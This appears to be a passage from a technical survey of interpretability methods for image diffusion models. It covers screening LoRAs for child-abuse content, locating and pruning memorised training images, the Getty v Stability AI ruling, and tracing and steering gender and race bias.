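The perfect detection rates may partly reflect the files' sources, because the illegal LoRAs came from a different place than the legal ones. People who make and exchange illegal LoRAs may share tools or habits that CivitAI users do not, and a classifier could detect traces of these. The tests on legal material make this less likely for Gaussian probing than for raw weights, but do not rule it out. Outsiders cannot check because the team withheld the origin of the files for good security reasons. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the classes are separable under current conditions, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in use.

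### Most flags will be wrong

Harmful LoRAs are presumably a small minority of uploads, and this limits what even a very good detector can do. Suppose a site receives 100,000 LoRAs, of which 100 are harmful, and that its detector catches all 100 with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless files, which is 999. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{100}{100 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

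At the 4.21% false-positive rate from FLUX.1-dev, the detector would flag about 4,200 harmless files, and only 2% of its flags would be correct. Missing some harmful files makes less difference. At a false-positive rate of 1%, catching 81 harmful files instead of 100 lowers the share of correct flags from 9% to between 7% and 8%. A platform estimating how much work a detector will create should therefore worry more about false positives than about the last few percentage points of detection.

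For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.1%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a tester would need to screen about 3,000 harmless LoRAs for each base model without a single false flag. That is more LoRAs than Suriyakumar and colleagues had.

The detector is still useful because it narrows 100,000 files to 1,099 and raises the share of harmful ones from 0.1% to 9%. But the site cannot remove all the flagged files without punishing about 1,000 innocent uploaders, and its reviewers cannot generate pictures to settle a case. They can compare the file's description, its sample pictures and the uploader's other files, or hold the file back for a check with a second method. In Britain, an authorised tester could take over the remaining cases once the regulations exist.

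### Reading the weights alone

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute screen LoRAs from their weights, without running the network, in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. They first examined 63,288 image LoRAs on a large hosting platform to see how much a moderator could learn from the accompanying metadata. Only 21% of the files came with a detailed training record, and another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders also control all of this metadata. The weights are harder to falsify because the LoRA needs them to work.

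Their method starts from a simple model of what a LoRA does to one weight matrix. To add a subject to pictures, the update has to recognise when the subject is wanted, and then push the layer's output in a direction that leads to the subject. The simplest matrix that does both is

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w\, a^{\top}$$

Here $a$ is the cue in the layer's input, $w$ is the direction that the update adds to the output, and $\gamma$ is its strength. For an input $x$, the update produces

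$$\Delta W x = \gamma\,(a^{\top}x)\,w$$

The number $a^{\top}x$ measures how well the input matches the cue. The result always points along $w$ or directly against it, so a matrix of this form has rank one.

The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits any matrix into a sum of such rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

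The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length 1. If the update has rank one, there is only one piece, and $u_1$ is $w$ scaled to length 1, possibly with the opposite sign.

Take $w = (3, 4)$, $a = (1, 2, 2)$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lengths of $w$ and $a$ are 5 and 3, so $\sigma_1 = 0.1 \times 5 \times 3 = 1.5$, and $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Making the update four times as strong raises $\sigma_1$ to 6 but doesn't change $u_1$, which also doesn't depend on the cue $a$. Africa and colleagues therefore use the direction and ignore the size, which had caused the raw-weight classifier to make errors on CivitAI's files.

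Real updates have more than one piece, since LoRAs commonly have rank 16. Africa and colleagues prove that $u_1$ stays close to the subject direction as long as one piece dominates. If the main piece has size $\tau$ and everything else together has size $r < \tau$, the angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{r}{\tau - r}$$

When the rest is a fifth as large as the main piece, the angle is at most about 14 degrees. They also give a reason to expect one piece to dominate. Each training step adds a small rank-one matrix to the weights, and if these matrices keep pushing the output in roughly the same direction, so does their sum.

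To screen a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method computes $u_1$ for 16 cross-attention matrices and joins the results into one list of 12,480 numbers, which a simple classifier takes as input. This runs on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card.

### Learning about harm from harmless examples

The institute's researchers trained harmless LoRAs that differ in a property related to the harm, and tested whether a detector could identify that property from the weights. They did not train or test any illegal LoRAs. Their main benchmark has 957 LoRAs in seven categories, including birds, scenes, textures and human faces. The classifier distinguished each category from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.976. With shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to 0.50, the level expected by chance.

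Most categories came from separate datasets, so the classifier could have recognised the dataset instead of the subject. The researchers checked this with birds, for which they had two sources. A detector trained on one source and tested on the other scored 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when trained on both. It had learned something about birds in general, but a good part of the higher score came from learning features specific to the sources.

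The test most relevant to child safety was about age. The team trained 300 LoRAs on computer-generated faces of children, young people and adults, all from one dataset, and a classifier distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Across 270 further LoRAs, trained on sets in which 10% to 90% of the pictures showed children, the estimated probability of "child" rose steadily with the actual share of children and passed one half at about 55%.

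A screening tool must also avoid confident age predictions for files that have nothing to do with age. On 627 LoRAs of birds, scenes and other unrelated subjects, the age classifier gave no group a probability above 0.7, and its average top probability was 0.367, barely more than the one third expected from guessing. Zero confident mistakes in 627 files is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, or about 600 in 100,000 files.

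Africa and colleagues also trained 60 LoRAs whose training on age affected the images only when the prompt contained a particular word. The classifier still recovered the age group with an AUROC of 0.83, scoring 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for young people. The paper compares its scores with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for an AUROC is 0.5, so the 0.83 result is good but not as far above chance as the paper suggests.

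These results do not show that the method finds CSAM. An age detector would flag a LoRA of a child's face even if it was trained on a parent's holiday photographs or an illustrator's picture book. The harm lies in the combination of children and sexual content, which the team could not lawfully test. Someone might combine an age detector with a detector for adult content, but an authorised organisation would have to test whether the two recognise files that contain both, and the answer is unknown until then.

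### Choosing between the two methods

Africa and colleagues ran both methods on the same LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores are AUROCs.

| Task | Leading singular vectors | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Their version of Gaussian probing read only the middle block of the U-Net, which contains the h-space activations. Suriyakumar and colleagues had found that combining several layers works better. They had also found that reading the text encoder is essential on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it raised the share of adult LoRAs that the classifier caught by 28 percentage points. The comparison therefore probably understates what Gaussian probing can do.

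Combining the two methods raised the AUROC on the seven categories to between 0.993 and 0.995, so they make partly different mistakes. Requiring both methods to flag a file could therefore greatly reduce false positives. If their mistakes were fully independent and each had a false-positive rate of 1%, both would flag only about 10 of the 99,900 harmless files, while either one alone would flag 999. In practice the mistakes will overlap, since both methods may misclassify an unusual but harmless LoRA, and no study has yet measured the overlap on files from a hosting site.

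A large site could run the weight-based method on every upload, because it takes almost no computing power, and use Gaussian probing only on files that look suspicious. But then any harmful file that the weight-based method passed would never be probed. Until someone has tested the weight-based method on illegal LoRAs, a site with enough computing power has good reason to run both methods on every upload.

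### Where neither method has been tested

Each detector works for one base model. The layers of SDXL and FLUX have different sizes from those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a classifier for one cannot process the lists from another. The method transfers well, however. Africa and colleagues used it to build new detectors for SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, which recovered the age group with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.978. But when a new base model becomes popular, hosts have no detector until somebody has collected or trained labelled LoRAs for it. With the benign-proxy approach, a safety team can train harmless LoRAs on the day the model comes out, whereas Gaussian probing, as Suriyakumar and colleagues used it for CSAM, requires authorities to have found enough illegal examples first.

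Both teams also studied the simplest kind of file. Every LoRA in the institute's benchmark covers a single subject, while people on hosting sites merge LoRAs, stack several at once and train existing ones further. Gaussian probing likewise tests only for direct training on harmful material. A clean result from either method is therefore weak evidence about what a file can do in combination with others, and no evidence about whether the base model can produce harmful images without a LoRA. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave screening whole pretrained models to future work, where labelled examples would be even scarcer.

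### Does a classifier on activations explain anything?

Suriyakumar and colleagues accurately describe their approach as functional rather than mechanistic. Their classifier shows that information about a LoRA's training can be read from the activations, which is the weakest of the three kinds of claim that interpretability researchers make. Averaging over all steps and starting points also discards information about where and when the LoRA changes the computation, which a mechanistic account would need. A host can still use a reliable prediction without an explanation, much as a doctor can use a blood test before anyone knows why it works. But without an explanation, nobody can tell in advance whether the prediction will remain reliable when training practices change.

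The weight-based method comes closer to an explanation because it rests on a specific idea of how an update works, which makes testable predictions. The output direction $u_1$ should reveal more about the subject than the cue direction $v_1$, and it did, with an AUROC of 0.979 compared with 0.822 for $v_1$. Direction should also matter more than size, and a classifier given only the size of each layer's update scored 0.850. If one piece dominates, adding the second and third directions should help little, and doing so raised the score only to 0.985.

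These results are about reading $u_1$, and they do not show that it causes the subject to appear in the picture. Researchers could test that on a lawful subject such as woodpeckers by removing the leading piece from each layer's update, generating pictures, and checking whether the woodpeckers disappear. They would also need to check that removing a random piece of the same size does not have this effect. Africa and colleagues suggest suppressing a concept in this way as future work.

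## Finding training images that the model has memorised

The weights of a LoRA can reveal what kind of pictures are in its training data. A base model's weights sometimes reveal much more, because the right prompt makes the model reproduce a particular training image, which researchers call memorisation. For example, a model has memorised a photograph, rather than just learned the concept of a car, if it draws the same car in front of the same house from every random starting point.

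Researchers distinguish two main kinds of memorisation. In verbatim memorisation, the output matches the training image almost pixel for pixel. In template memorisation, the model copies part of the image, such as the background or the composition, and varies the rest. Stable Diffusion 1.4 memorises some podcast covers verbatim and some pictures of iPhone cases as templates.

Memorisation can leak private photographs or medical images, and a user may publish a copy of a protected picture without realising it. A company can reduce copying by altering prompts or attention weights during generation, but anyone who downloads the model can turn this off. Removing duplicate pictures from the training data also helps, but requires retraining the model. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that a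 model retrained without its memorised examples can memorise others instead. Researchers have therefore tried to find where a trained model stores a memorised image and remove it.

### Measuring a copy

The usual measure is SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

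The maximum is 1. Researchers usually count a generated image as a copy if its similarity to the training image is above 0.7.

This threshold misses template copies. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) reports a median SSCD similarity of 0.83 for prompts that trigger verbatim copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 0.04 for prompts that trigger template copies. To find template copies, an auditor also has to compare parts of the images, such as their backgrounds.

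An auditor who doesn't have the training data can still look for signs of memorisation. The simplest is that a prompt produces nearly the same picture from every random starting point. Another appears in the guidance calculation: Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that the prompted and unprompted noise predictions differ much more for memorised prompts than for others. Hintersdorf and colleagues use a third sign, which takes only one denoising step per starting point. They subtract the starting noise $x_T$ from the network's first noise prediction:

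$$\delta = \hat\epsilon(x_T, \text{prompt}) - x_T$$

For a memorised prompt, $\delta$ looks much the same whatever the starting noise. The researchers compare pairs of these differences using SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity, and treat a prompt as memorised if the highest score is above 0.428. This threshold is the average score for 50,000 ordinary prompts plus one standard deviation. It will also flag a fair number of harmless prompts, so it is best used to select prompts for a closer look.

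### How NeMo finds the neurons

Hintersdorf and colleagues' method, NeMo, searches for neurons responsible for memorisation in the value layers of cross-attention, which compute the information each word passes to the image. It switches neurons off to see whether the copying stops, unlike causal tracing, which restores activations to see whether missing content returns. NeMo examines only the downward and middle blocks of the U-Net, because blocking the value layers in the upward blocks barely affected memorisation.

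1. For each neuron, record the average activation $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over ordinary prompts.
2. Run the memorised prompt and compute how unusual each neuron's activation $a$ is:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

3. Switch off every neuron whose $z$ is above 5 or below −5, and measure the similarity of the first steps again.
4. If it is still above 0.428, lower the limit on $z$ by 0.25, add the most active neurons of each layer, and repeat.
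5. Switch the selected neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then one by one. Drop any whose return does not bring the copying back.

If a neuron averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and reaches 0.50 on the memorised prompt, its $z$ is 6, so it becomes a candidate in the first round. The last step reduced the median number of neurons per image from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim images and from 674.5 to 21 for templates.

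The next table gives the results for verbatim copies. The last column is a CLIP score.

| Change | Similarity to the training image | Similarity among the generated pictures | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Random neurons off | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| NeMo's neurons off | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Four random tokens added to the prompt | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

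Switching off about four neurons stopped most of the copying, made the pictures varied and hardly changed how well they matched the prompt. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers did almost nothing. Adding random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt worked about as well as switching off the chosen neurons, but a user can leave the tokens out.

NeMo found a single responsible neuron for 28 verbatim prompts, and five or fewer for two thirds of all verbatim prompts. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Templates were spread across more neurons, and about a third of them involved 50 or more. Switching off up to 750 of the neurons NeMo found did not noticeably reduce the quality of ordinary pictures.

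Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that the four neurons trigger the copying of a photograph and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out. They did not claim that the photograph is stored in those neurons.

### A region that memorised images share

Chavhan and colleagues looked for weights that many memorised images use in common. They worked on the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which process each image region separately after attention. Their score for a weight multiplies its size by the strength of the input it receives over a set of memorised prompts:

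$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert H_j \rVert$$

A weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 4 scores 2.0, more than a weight of 1.5 with an input strength of 1. The method selects a weight if its score is in the top 1% of its row and higher than its score with an empty prompt. It collects the selected weights over a few denoising steps and sets them to zero, which is called pruning.

The researchers drew ten sets of ten prompts from 500 known memorised prompts and identified largely the same weights with each set. They concluded that memorised images share a small subspace of the model, which engineers can prune once instead of image by image.

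Chavhan and colleagues emphasise that each set contained less than 1% of the weights, but this is limited evidence that the subspace is small, because their rule selects only from the top 1% at each step. The overlap between sets is more informative, since two random selections of 1% would share almost none of their weights. However, the rule compares memorised prompts with an empty prompt, so it may also select weights that respond strongly to any detailed prompt.

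### Reaching the image after pruning

Both methods choose what to prune by running captions known to trigger the copies. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) asked whether other inputs could still produce the same images after pruning. All five NeMo researchers took part, so they were partly testing their own earlier conclusion.

The model could still generate copies of the memorised images. The table shows the share of memorised images for which at least one of ten generated pictures was a copy. The "other inputs" went into the denoising network in encoded form and need not correspond to anything a user could type.

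| Model | Pruning method | Original captions | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Shared subspace | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Shared subspace | 0% | 53% |

NeMo's 20% with the original captions is compatible with the median similarity of 0.09 in the earlier study. The median can be low even if the model still copies a minority of images, while the 20% figure counts an image even if only one attempt in ten succeeds. An auditor concerned about a leak should report this kind of percentage rather than a median.

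The encoded prompt could itself contain the picture, since in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it has 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the latent of the finished image. To check this, Kowalczuk and colleagues applied the same procedure, with the same amount of effort, to training images that the model had not memorised. The results resembled those images in subject, but the procedure reproduced none of them in the main comparison and 2% in a related test. With about ten times as much effort, it could reproduce arbitrary images. The procedure therefore distinguishes memorised images only if the tester limits the effort and checks that limit on images that the model has not memorised.

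More aggressive pruning did not solve the problem. NeMo still failed after repeated rounds of pruning the neurons that the new inputs activated. The shared-subspace method did remove the images when it pruned 10% of the weights instead of 1%, but this substantially damaged the model's ability to generate pictures.

### Is memorisation local?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local. In addition to the pruning results, they base this on three measurements using 100 different inputs that all reproduced one image that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised.

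They first measured the distances between the inputs that trigger the image. These inputs were at least as spread out as the encodings of 100 randomly chosen ordinary prompts, so they do not cluster around the image's caption.

They then compared the activations that the inputs caused at the first denoising step, always from the same noise. The activations differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that produce different memorised images. This is hardly surprising in the value layers that NeMo searches, because those layers compute their output from the encoded prompt alone, and very different inputs nearly always produce different outputs. The feed-forward layers provide better evidence because they also receive information from the image. The differences there were slightly smaller but still large, and an analysis of all the U-Net's layers gave similar results.

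Finally, they ran both pruning methods on each input and compared the weights selected. They measured agreement as intersection over union, so two sets of four neurons with three in common have an agreement of 3/5, or 0.6. The shared-subspace method scored below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo scored about 0.6 in the first value layer and above 0.8 in the other six. But in three of those six it selected nothing to prune, and the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement.

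For both methods, agreement between inputs for the same image was about as high as agreement between prompts for different memorised images. This is strong evidence against the idea that each image has its own set of weights. It counts less against Chavhan and colleagues' claim that memorised images share a region, since a shared region would also produce similar agreement in both cases. The agreement of 0.6 in NeMo's first layer is also far above chance, because two random choices of four neurons from several hundred would rarely overlap. However, pruning the proposed region left most of the images reachable, which is stronger evidence against a shared region.

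The main results of the two sides are compatible. NeMo identified neurons that a known caption needs to trigger a copy, and Kowalczuk and colleagues showed that other inputs can trigger the same copy without those neurons. Neither result locates the part of the network that generates the image once triggered. The different inputs might still lead to a common internal state at later denoising steps, which the activation measurements did not cover.

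### Retraining the whole model

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose a remedy that changes all the model's weights. They first use a pruned model to make substitute images with the same subject and style as the memorised image but different details. They then train the original model to produce these substitutes from inputs that previously yielded the memorised image, and mix in ordinary captioned images to preserve its general abilities.

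After five passes through the training data, other inputs could reproduce only 2% of the memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Image quality did not suffer. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, improved from 14.44 to 13.61. Training only a LoRA did not work. SISS, an existing method for making a model forget a single training picture, left 39% of the images reproducible. Two methods designed to erase whole concepts, not memorised images, left 97% and 98% reproducible.

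The 2% may be too optimistic, because the researchers used the same kind of search to train the model and to test it. A different search might find images that theirs missed.

### What an auditor can conclude from pruning

If a company prunes a model and the known caption no longer produces the image, an auditor can conclude that the pruning blocked that caption. To conclude that the selected neurons were responsible, the auditor also needs to see that pruning random neurons doesn't have the same effect. Even then, the model may still contain the image, because an intervention can hide an image or a whole concept without removing it.

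How much this matters depends on who has access to the model. Users of a hosted service can only type prompts, so blocking the known captions gives some protection. Testing other wordings is still worthwhile, because Chavhan and colleagues describe a third kind of memorisation in which a prompt produces a training image that originally had a different caption. When a company releases the weights, anyone can give the network inputs that no prompt would produce, so the company should not describe a pruned image as deleted.

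All these experiments used U-Nets from 2022, so they don't show how memorisation works in diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1-dev. Kowalczuk and colleagues explain that newer models memorise less because developers remove more duplicates from the training data, and that only Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts. However, failing to find memorised prompts is weak evidence that a model has none. In 2024, Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 2, but Kowalczuk and colleagues later found enough in version 2.0 to repeat their main test.

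### Do the weights contain copies in law?

English law makes it unlawful to import or distribute an "infringing copy" of a protected work if the person knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice considered whether the weights of Stable Diffusion are such a copy. Getty, a picture agency, alleged that Stability AI had trained the model on millions of its photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and it dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

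Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying, not because they contained its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible file can be an infringing copy, but held that it must have contained a copy at some point. In her view, the weights never had, unlike a memory chip in an earlier case, which was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data.

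Experiments like NeMo's played no part in that conclusion, because both sides accepted that the weights do not store the pictures. The judge did draw on more general technical evidence. Sookman (2025) recounts in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* that an expert compared the size of one of the training datasets, about 220 terabytes, with that of the early versions' weights, 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset is about 64,000 times larger, so the weights cannot hold all of it, but the comparison does not rule out a small number of copies. Five hundred images compressed to 50 kilobytes each would take up 25 megabytes, less than 1% of the weights file.

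According to Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*, the experts in the trade mark part of the case agreed that Stable Diffusion sometimes drew Getty's watermarks because of memorisation and overfitting. The watermark logo appeared on a great many training pictures, so this does not establish that the model had memorised any particular photograph.

A future claimant could argue that a model's weights contain a copy of a specific picture, which Getty did not argue. A near-perfect copy produced from an ordinary caption would probably be the most persuasive evidence. If the picture appeared only from a specially constructed input, the defendant could argue that the input had supplied it. The claimant would then need a comparison with images that the model had not memorised.

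Getty has appealed, and the judge who gave permission in December 2025 saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", according to Tobitt (2025), *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal. A key question, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI Getty granted permission to appeal*, is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. If Getty wins on this point, claimants will not need to prove memorisation to show that a model is an infringing copy. If it loses, evidence from inside a model could still matter in deciding whether that model contains a copy.

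The outcome matters most for models that people can download. The High Court judge found that, if she was wrong about the law, downloading the weights to a computer in Britain would count as importing them, but using Stability's hosted service on foreign servers would not. Courts elsewhere may decide differently. The ruling does not bind courts in other Commonwealth countries, though Sookman expects them to treat it as persuasive.

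## Tracing social bias to internal features

An image generator can learn biases from its training data without copying any single picture. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, prompted four versions of Stable Diffusion for pictures of a programmer, and every version generated a man at least 97% of the time. The prompts didn't specify gender, so the results show each model's default, meaning the gender it generates most often when the prompt leaves it open.

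### What an output audit counts

An output audit counts who appears in a model's images. Gupta and Brown wrote five neutral prompts for each of 20 occupations, generated 20 images per prompt with each model, and labelled the faces with DeepFace, a face-analysis program. Men appeared in 76% of the 8,000 images. Women make up 48% of American scientists but 1% to 18% of the scientists in the generated images, depending on the model. The share of men was 77% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 81% in SDXL and 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so a newer model is not always more balanced.

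With 100 images per occupation, a measured share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Comparisons between individual prompts are less reliable. If the true share of men is 80%, the share measured in samples of 20 images varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The differences between prompts that Gupta and Brown measured averaged 10 to 13 points, so much of the difference may be noise.

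Counting men and women also can't reveal gender bias when the prompt already specifies a gender. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated paired images, one of a man and one of a woman in the same job, from the same starting noise. The men were more often doing the job, while the women were more often posing or idle. Women also looked younger than men on average in 79 of 80 combinations of occupation and generator.

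Auditors look inside the model for the features that drive a biased default and for the layers and denoising steps at which it forms. Engineers can use these findings to change the default without retraining the model.

### Where and when the default forms

According to *LightFair* (2025), Stable Diffusion's text encoder introduces bias and its denoising network amplifies it. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for where the denoising network determines attributes that the prompt leaves unspecified. They generated people from neutral prompts, labelled the finished images, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from activations. Probes placed after self-attention layers were more accurate than those placed after cross-attention layers.

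In their explanation, a neutral prompt has no gender word for cross-attention to pass on, so gender starts in the random noise, and self-attention combines scattered cues, such as hair in one region and lipstick in another, into one consistent person. Steering results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 support this. The original gender imbalance was equivalent to a 90:10 split. Steering after self-attention reduced it to about 56:44, while steering after cross-attention in the same blocks reduced it only to 76:24. But the explanation fits the prompt "a person" better than "a doctor", because cross-attention can also pass on an occupation's gender association.

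A model's activations also differ slightly depending on whether it draws a gender by default or because the prompt asks for it. A probe could tell men drawn by default from men drawn on request with 62% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A search using prompts that name a gender might therefore find different layers from those that set the default. In practice the difference may be small, since steering directions learned from the two kinds of prompt reduced gender bias about equally.

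Tracing bias also involves finding when attributes form during generation. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) reports that in FLUX.1 pictures of "an Iranian person", age and beard formed within the first three steps and gender at step 7, with little change after step 20. Chakraborty and colleagues used a prompt for one gender in the early steps, then switched to a prompt for the other. In three of four generators, the gender requested second appeared in only 50% to 81% of images.

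### FairFlow on diffusion transformers

FairFlow, Chen and colleagues' method for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, steers only the layers they had located by patching. When they examined attention at those layers, they found that the earliest ones spread attention across the whole picture and seem to set its rough structure. Layer 3 of Stable Diffusion 3 and layer 18 of FLUX.1-dev take in the most from the word for gender or race, and late layers spread the result across the image. These roles are interpretations of attention patterns. Because the prompts named the attribute, the roles may not describe how a model settles on a gender or race when the prompt leaves it out.

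A separate experiment on Stable Diffusion 3 did use neutral prompts. Early in generation, the activations of the prompt's words drifted towards those of the stereotyped version. When the researchers steered only the image patches, the word activations drifted in the opposite direction, so the partly generated image influences how the network represents the prompt. Chen and colleagues conclude that this feedback reinforces the stereotype, but confirming that would require blocking the feedback and counting the stereotyped images again.

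FairFlow learns and applies its steering vectors as follows:

1. Run the network on a pair of prompts, as in patching ("male firefighter" and "female firefighter"), from the same noisy latent.
2. Run the first prompt again with an adjustable vector added at each selected layer.
3. Adjust the vectors until the activations at those layers, and the network's output, resemble those for the second prompt. Penalise long vectors, which tend to pick up differences in background and lighting.
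4. When a user sends a neutral prompt, add the vectors to the image patches during the first 30% of the process.

At each selected layer, the activation $h$ becomes

$$\tilde h = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + \alpha c \rVert}\,(h + \alpha c)$$

where $c$ is the learned vector and $\alpha$ its strength. The fraction restores the activation's original length, which helps to protect image quality. The operator sets the mix of groups by choosing how often to apply each direction. The training in step 3 is essential: vectors made by simply subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's left the gender balance as poor as before.

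The researchers tested 100 occupations with six images each. The table gives the fairness score used in their random-layer test (1 means equal groups), the CLIP score, and MUSIQ, an automatic image-quality score.

| Model and attribute | Fairness | CLIP | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, gender | 0.084 → 0.600 | 0.712 → 0.704 | 0.735 → 0.725 |
| FLUX.1-dev, race | 0.164 → 0.489 | 0.712 → 0.703 | 0.735 → 0.728 |
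| FLUX.1-dev, both | 0.135 → 0.556 | 0.712 → 0.687 | 0.735 → 0.710 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, gender | 0.113 → 0.597 | 0.707 → 0.696 | 0.749 → 0.739 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, race | 0.176 → 0.656 | 0.707 → 0.703 | 0.749 → 0.736 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, both | 0.156 → 0.494 | 0.707 → 0.679 | 0.749 → 0.670 |

For two groups, the fairness score is $1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is one group's share. A score of 0.084 corresponds to a 96:4 split and 0.600 to 70:30, so the correction is large but incomplete. The score also depends on sample size. If each occupation is scored separately on six images, a generator that picks men and women with equal probability averages only about 0.69.

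Image quality and prompt match fell only slightly, except when FairFlow corrected both attributes at once on Stable Diffusion 3. On that model, Fair Diffusion, an older method, reached a higher gender score than FairFlow (0.648), but image quality fell from 0.749 to 0.484. FairFlow added 0.06 seconds per image, compared with six seconds for Fair Diffusion. When FairFlow corrected both attributes, a stronger setting lowered fairness from 0.494 to 0.336 and damaged the images.

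### Bias features in a U-Net

FairFlow learns one direction per attribute at each layer but does not reveal what each direction consists of. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of the U-Net's middle block into features, then looked for the features that drive gender, age and race. They studied Stable Diffusion and P2, a model that generates faces without a prompt.

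They first trained a simple classifier to read the attribute from the activations. Then they scored each feature by its influence on the classifier:

$$S_i = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(s' + a(s - s'))}{\partial s_i}\,da$$

Here $s_i$ is the feature's strength, $s_i'$ is a baseline such as zero, and $F$ is the classifier's probability for a group such as "male". The formula raises all features gradually from the baseline to their actual strengths and adds up the classifier's response to feature $i$. If a feature rises from 0 to 2 and the probability increases by an average of 0.1 per unit, the feature scores 0.2.

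The researchers summed each feature's scores over 1,000 images and kept the top 30 features. During generation, they picked a group at random for each batch and multiplied its features by a constant. The constants included 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for old age and 5 for black people. The next table gives the distance between the measured shares and equal shares, so lower is better.

| Attribute | P2 | Stable Diffusion |
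|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.226 → 0.002 | 0.564 → 0.046 |
| Age | 0.592 → 0.401 | 0.752 → 0.049 |
| Race | 0.718 → 0.447 | 0.558 → 0.401 |

The Stable Diffusion figures are averages over doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, with 500 images of each. The gender result is equivalent to moving from a 90:10 split to 53:47, but racial balance improved much less. Image quality did not decline, and the match with the prompt fell by about 1%.

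The SAE features and the influence score both contributed to the method's results. In P2, adjusting the SAE features with the highest activations increased the gender imbalance to 0.303. Applying the influence score to ordinary neurons reduced the imbalance to 0.072 but lowered image quality. Using the influence score to choose SAE features reduced it to 0.002 and still produced good images.

The gender features included short hair, a moustache and a sideways pose. "Gender" in this model is therefore a set of visual cues, some of which also belong to other attributes. The sideways pose counted towards both gender and age because it often appeared in pictures of older men.

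Steering does not always require an SAE. On the same Stable Diffusion test, Zaleska and colleagues steered with ordinary probe directions at two to four self-attention layers. The distances for gender (0.087) and age (0.133) were worse than with the SAE, but the distance for race (0.266) was better. Neither method can be ranked against FairFlow from these results, because FairFlow's developers tested it on other models and occupations.

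### A worked example

Suppose an auditor generates 100 images of "a photo of a doctor", and 84 appear to show men. The 95% interval for the true share is about 76% to 90%, so chance is unlikely to explain the skew. The auditor finds the features that drive apparent gender, then regenerates the images from the same 100 starting noise samples, strengthening the features for women in a randomly chosen half.

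| Prompt | Adjustment | Look male | Look female |
|---|---|---|---|
| a doctor | none | 84 | 16 |
| a doctor | on in half the images | 52 | 48 |
| a male doctor | on in half the images | 71 | 29 |
| a male doctor | off when the prompt names a gender | 99 | 1 |

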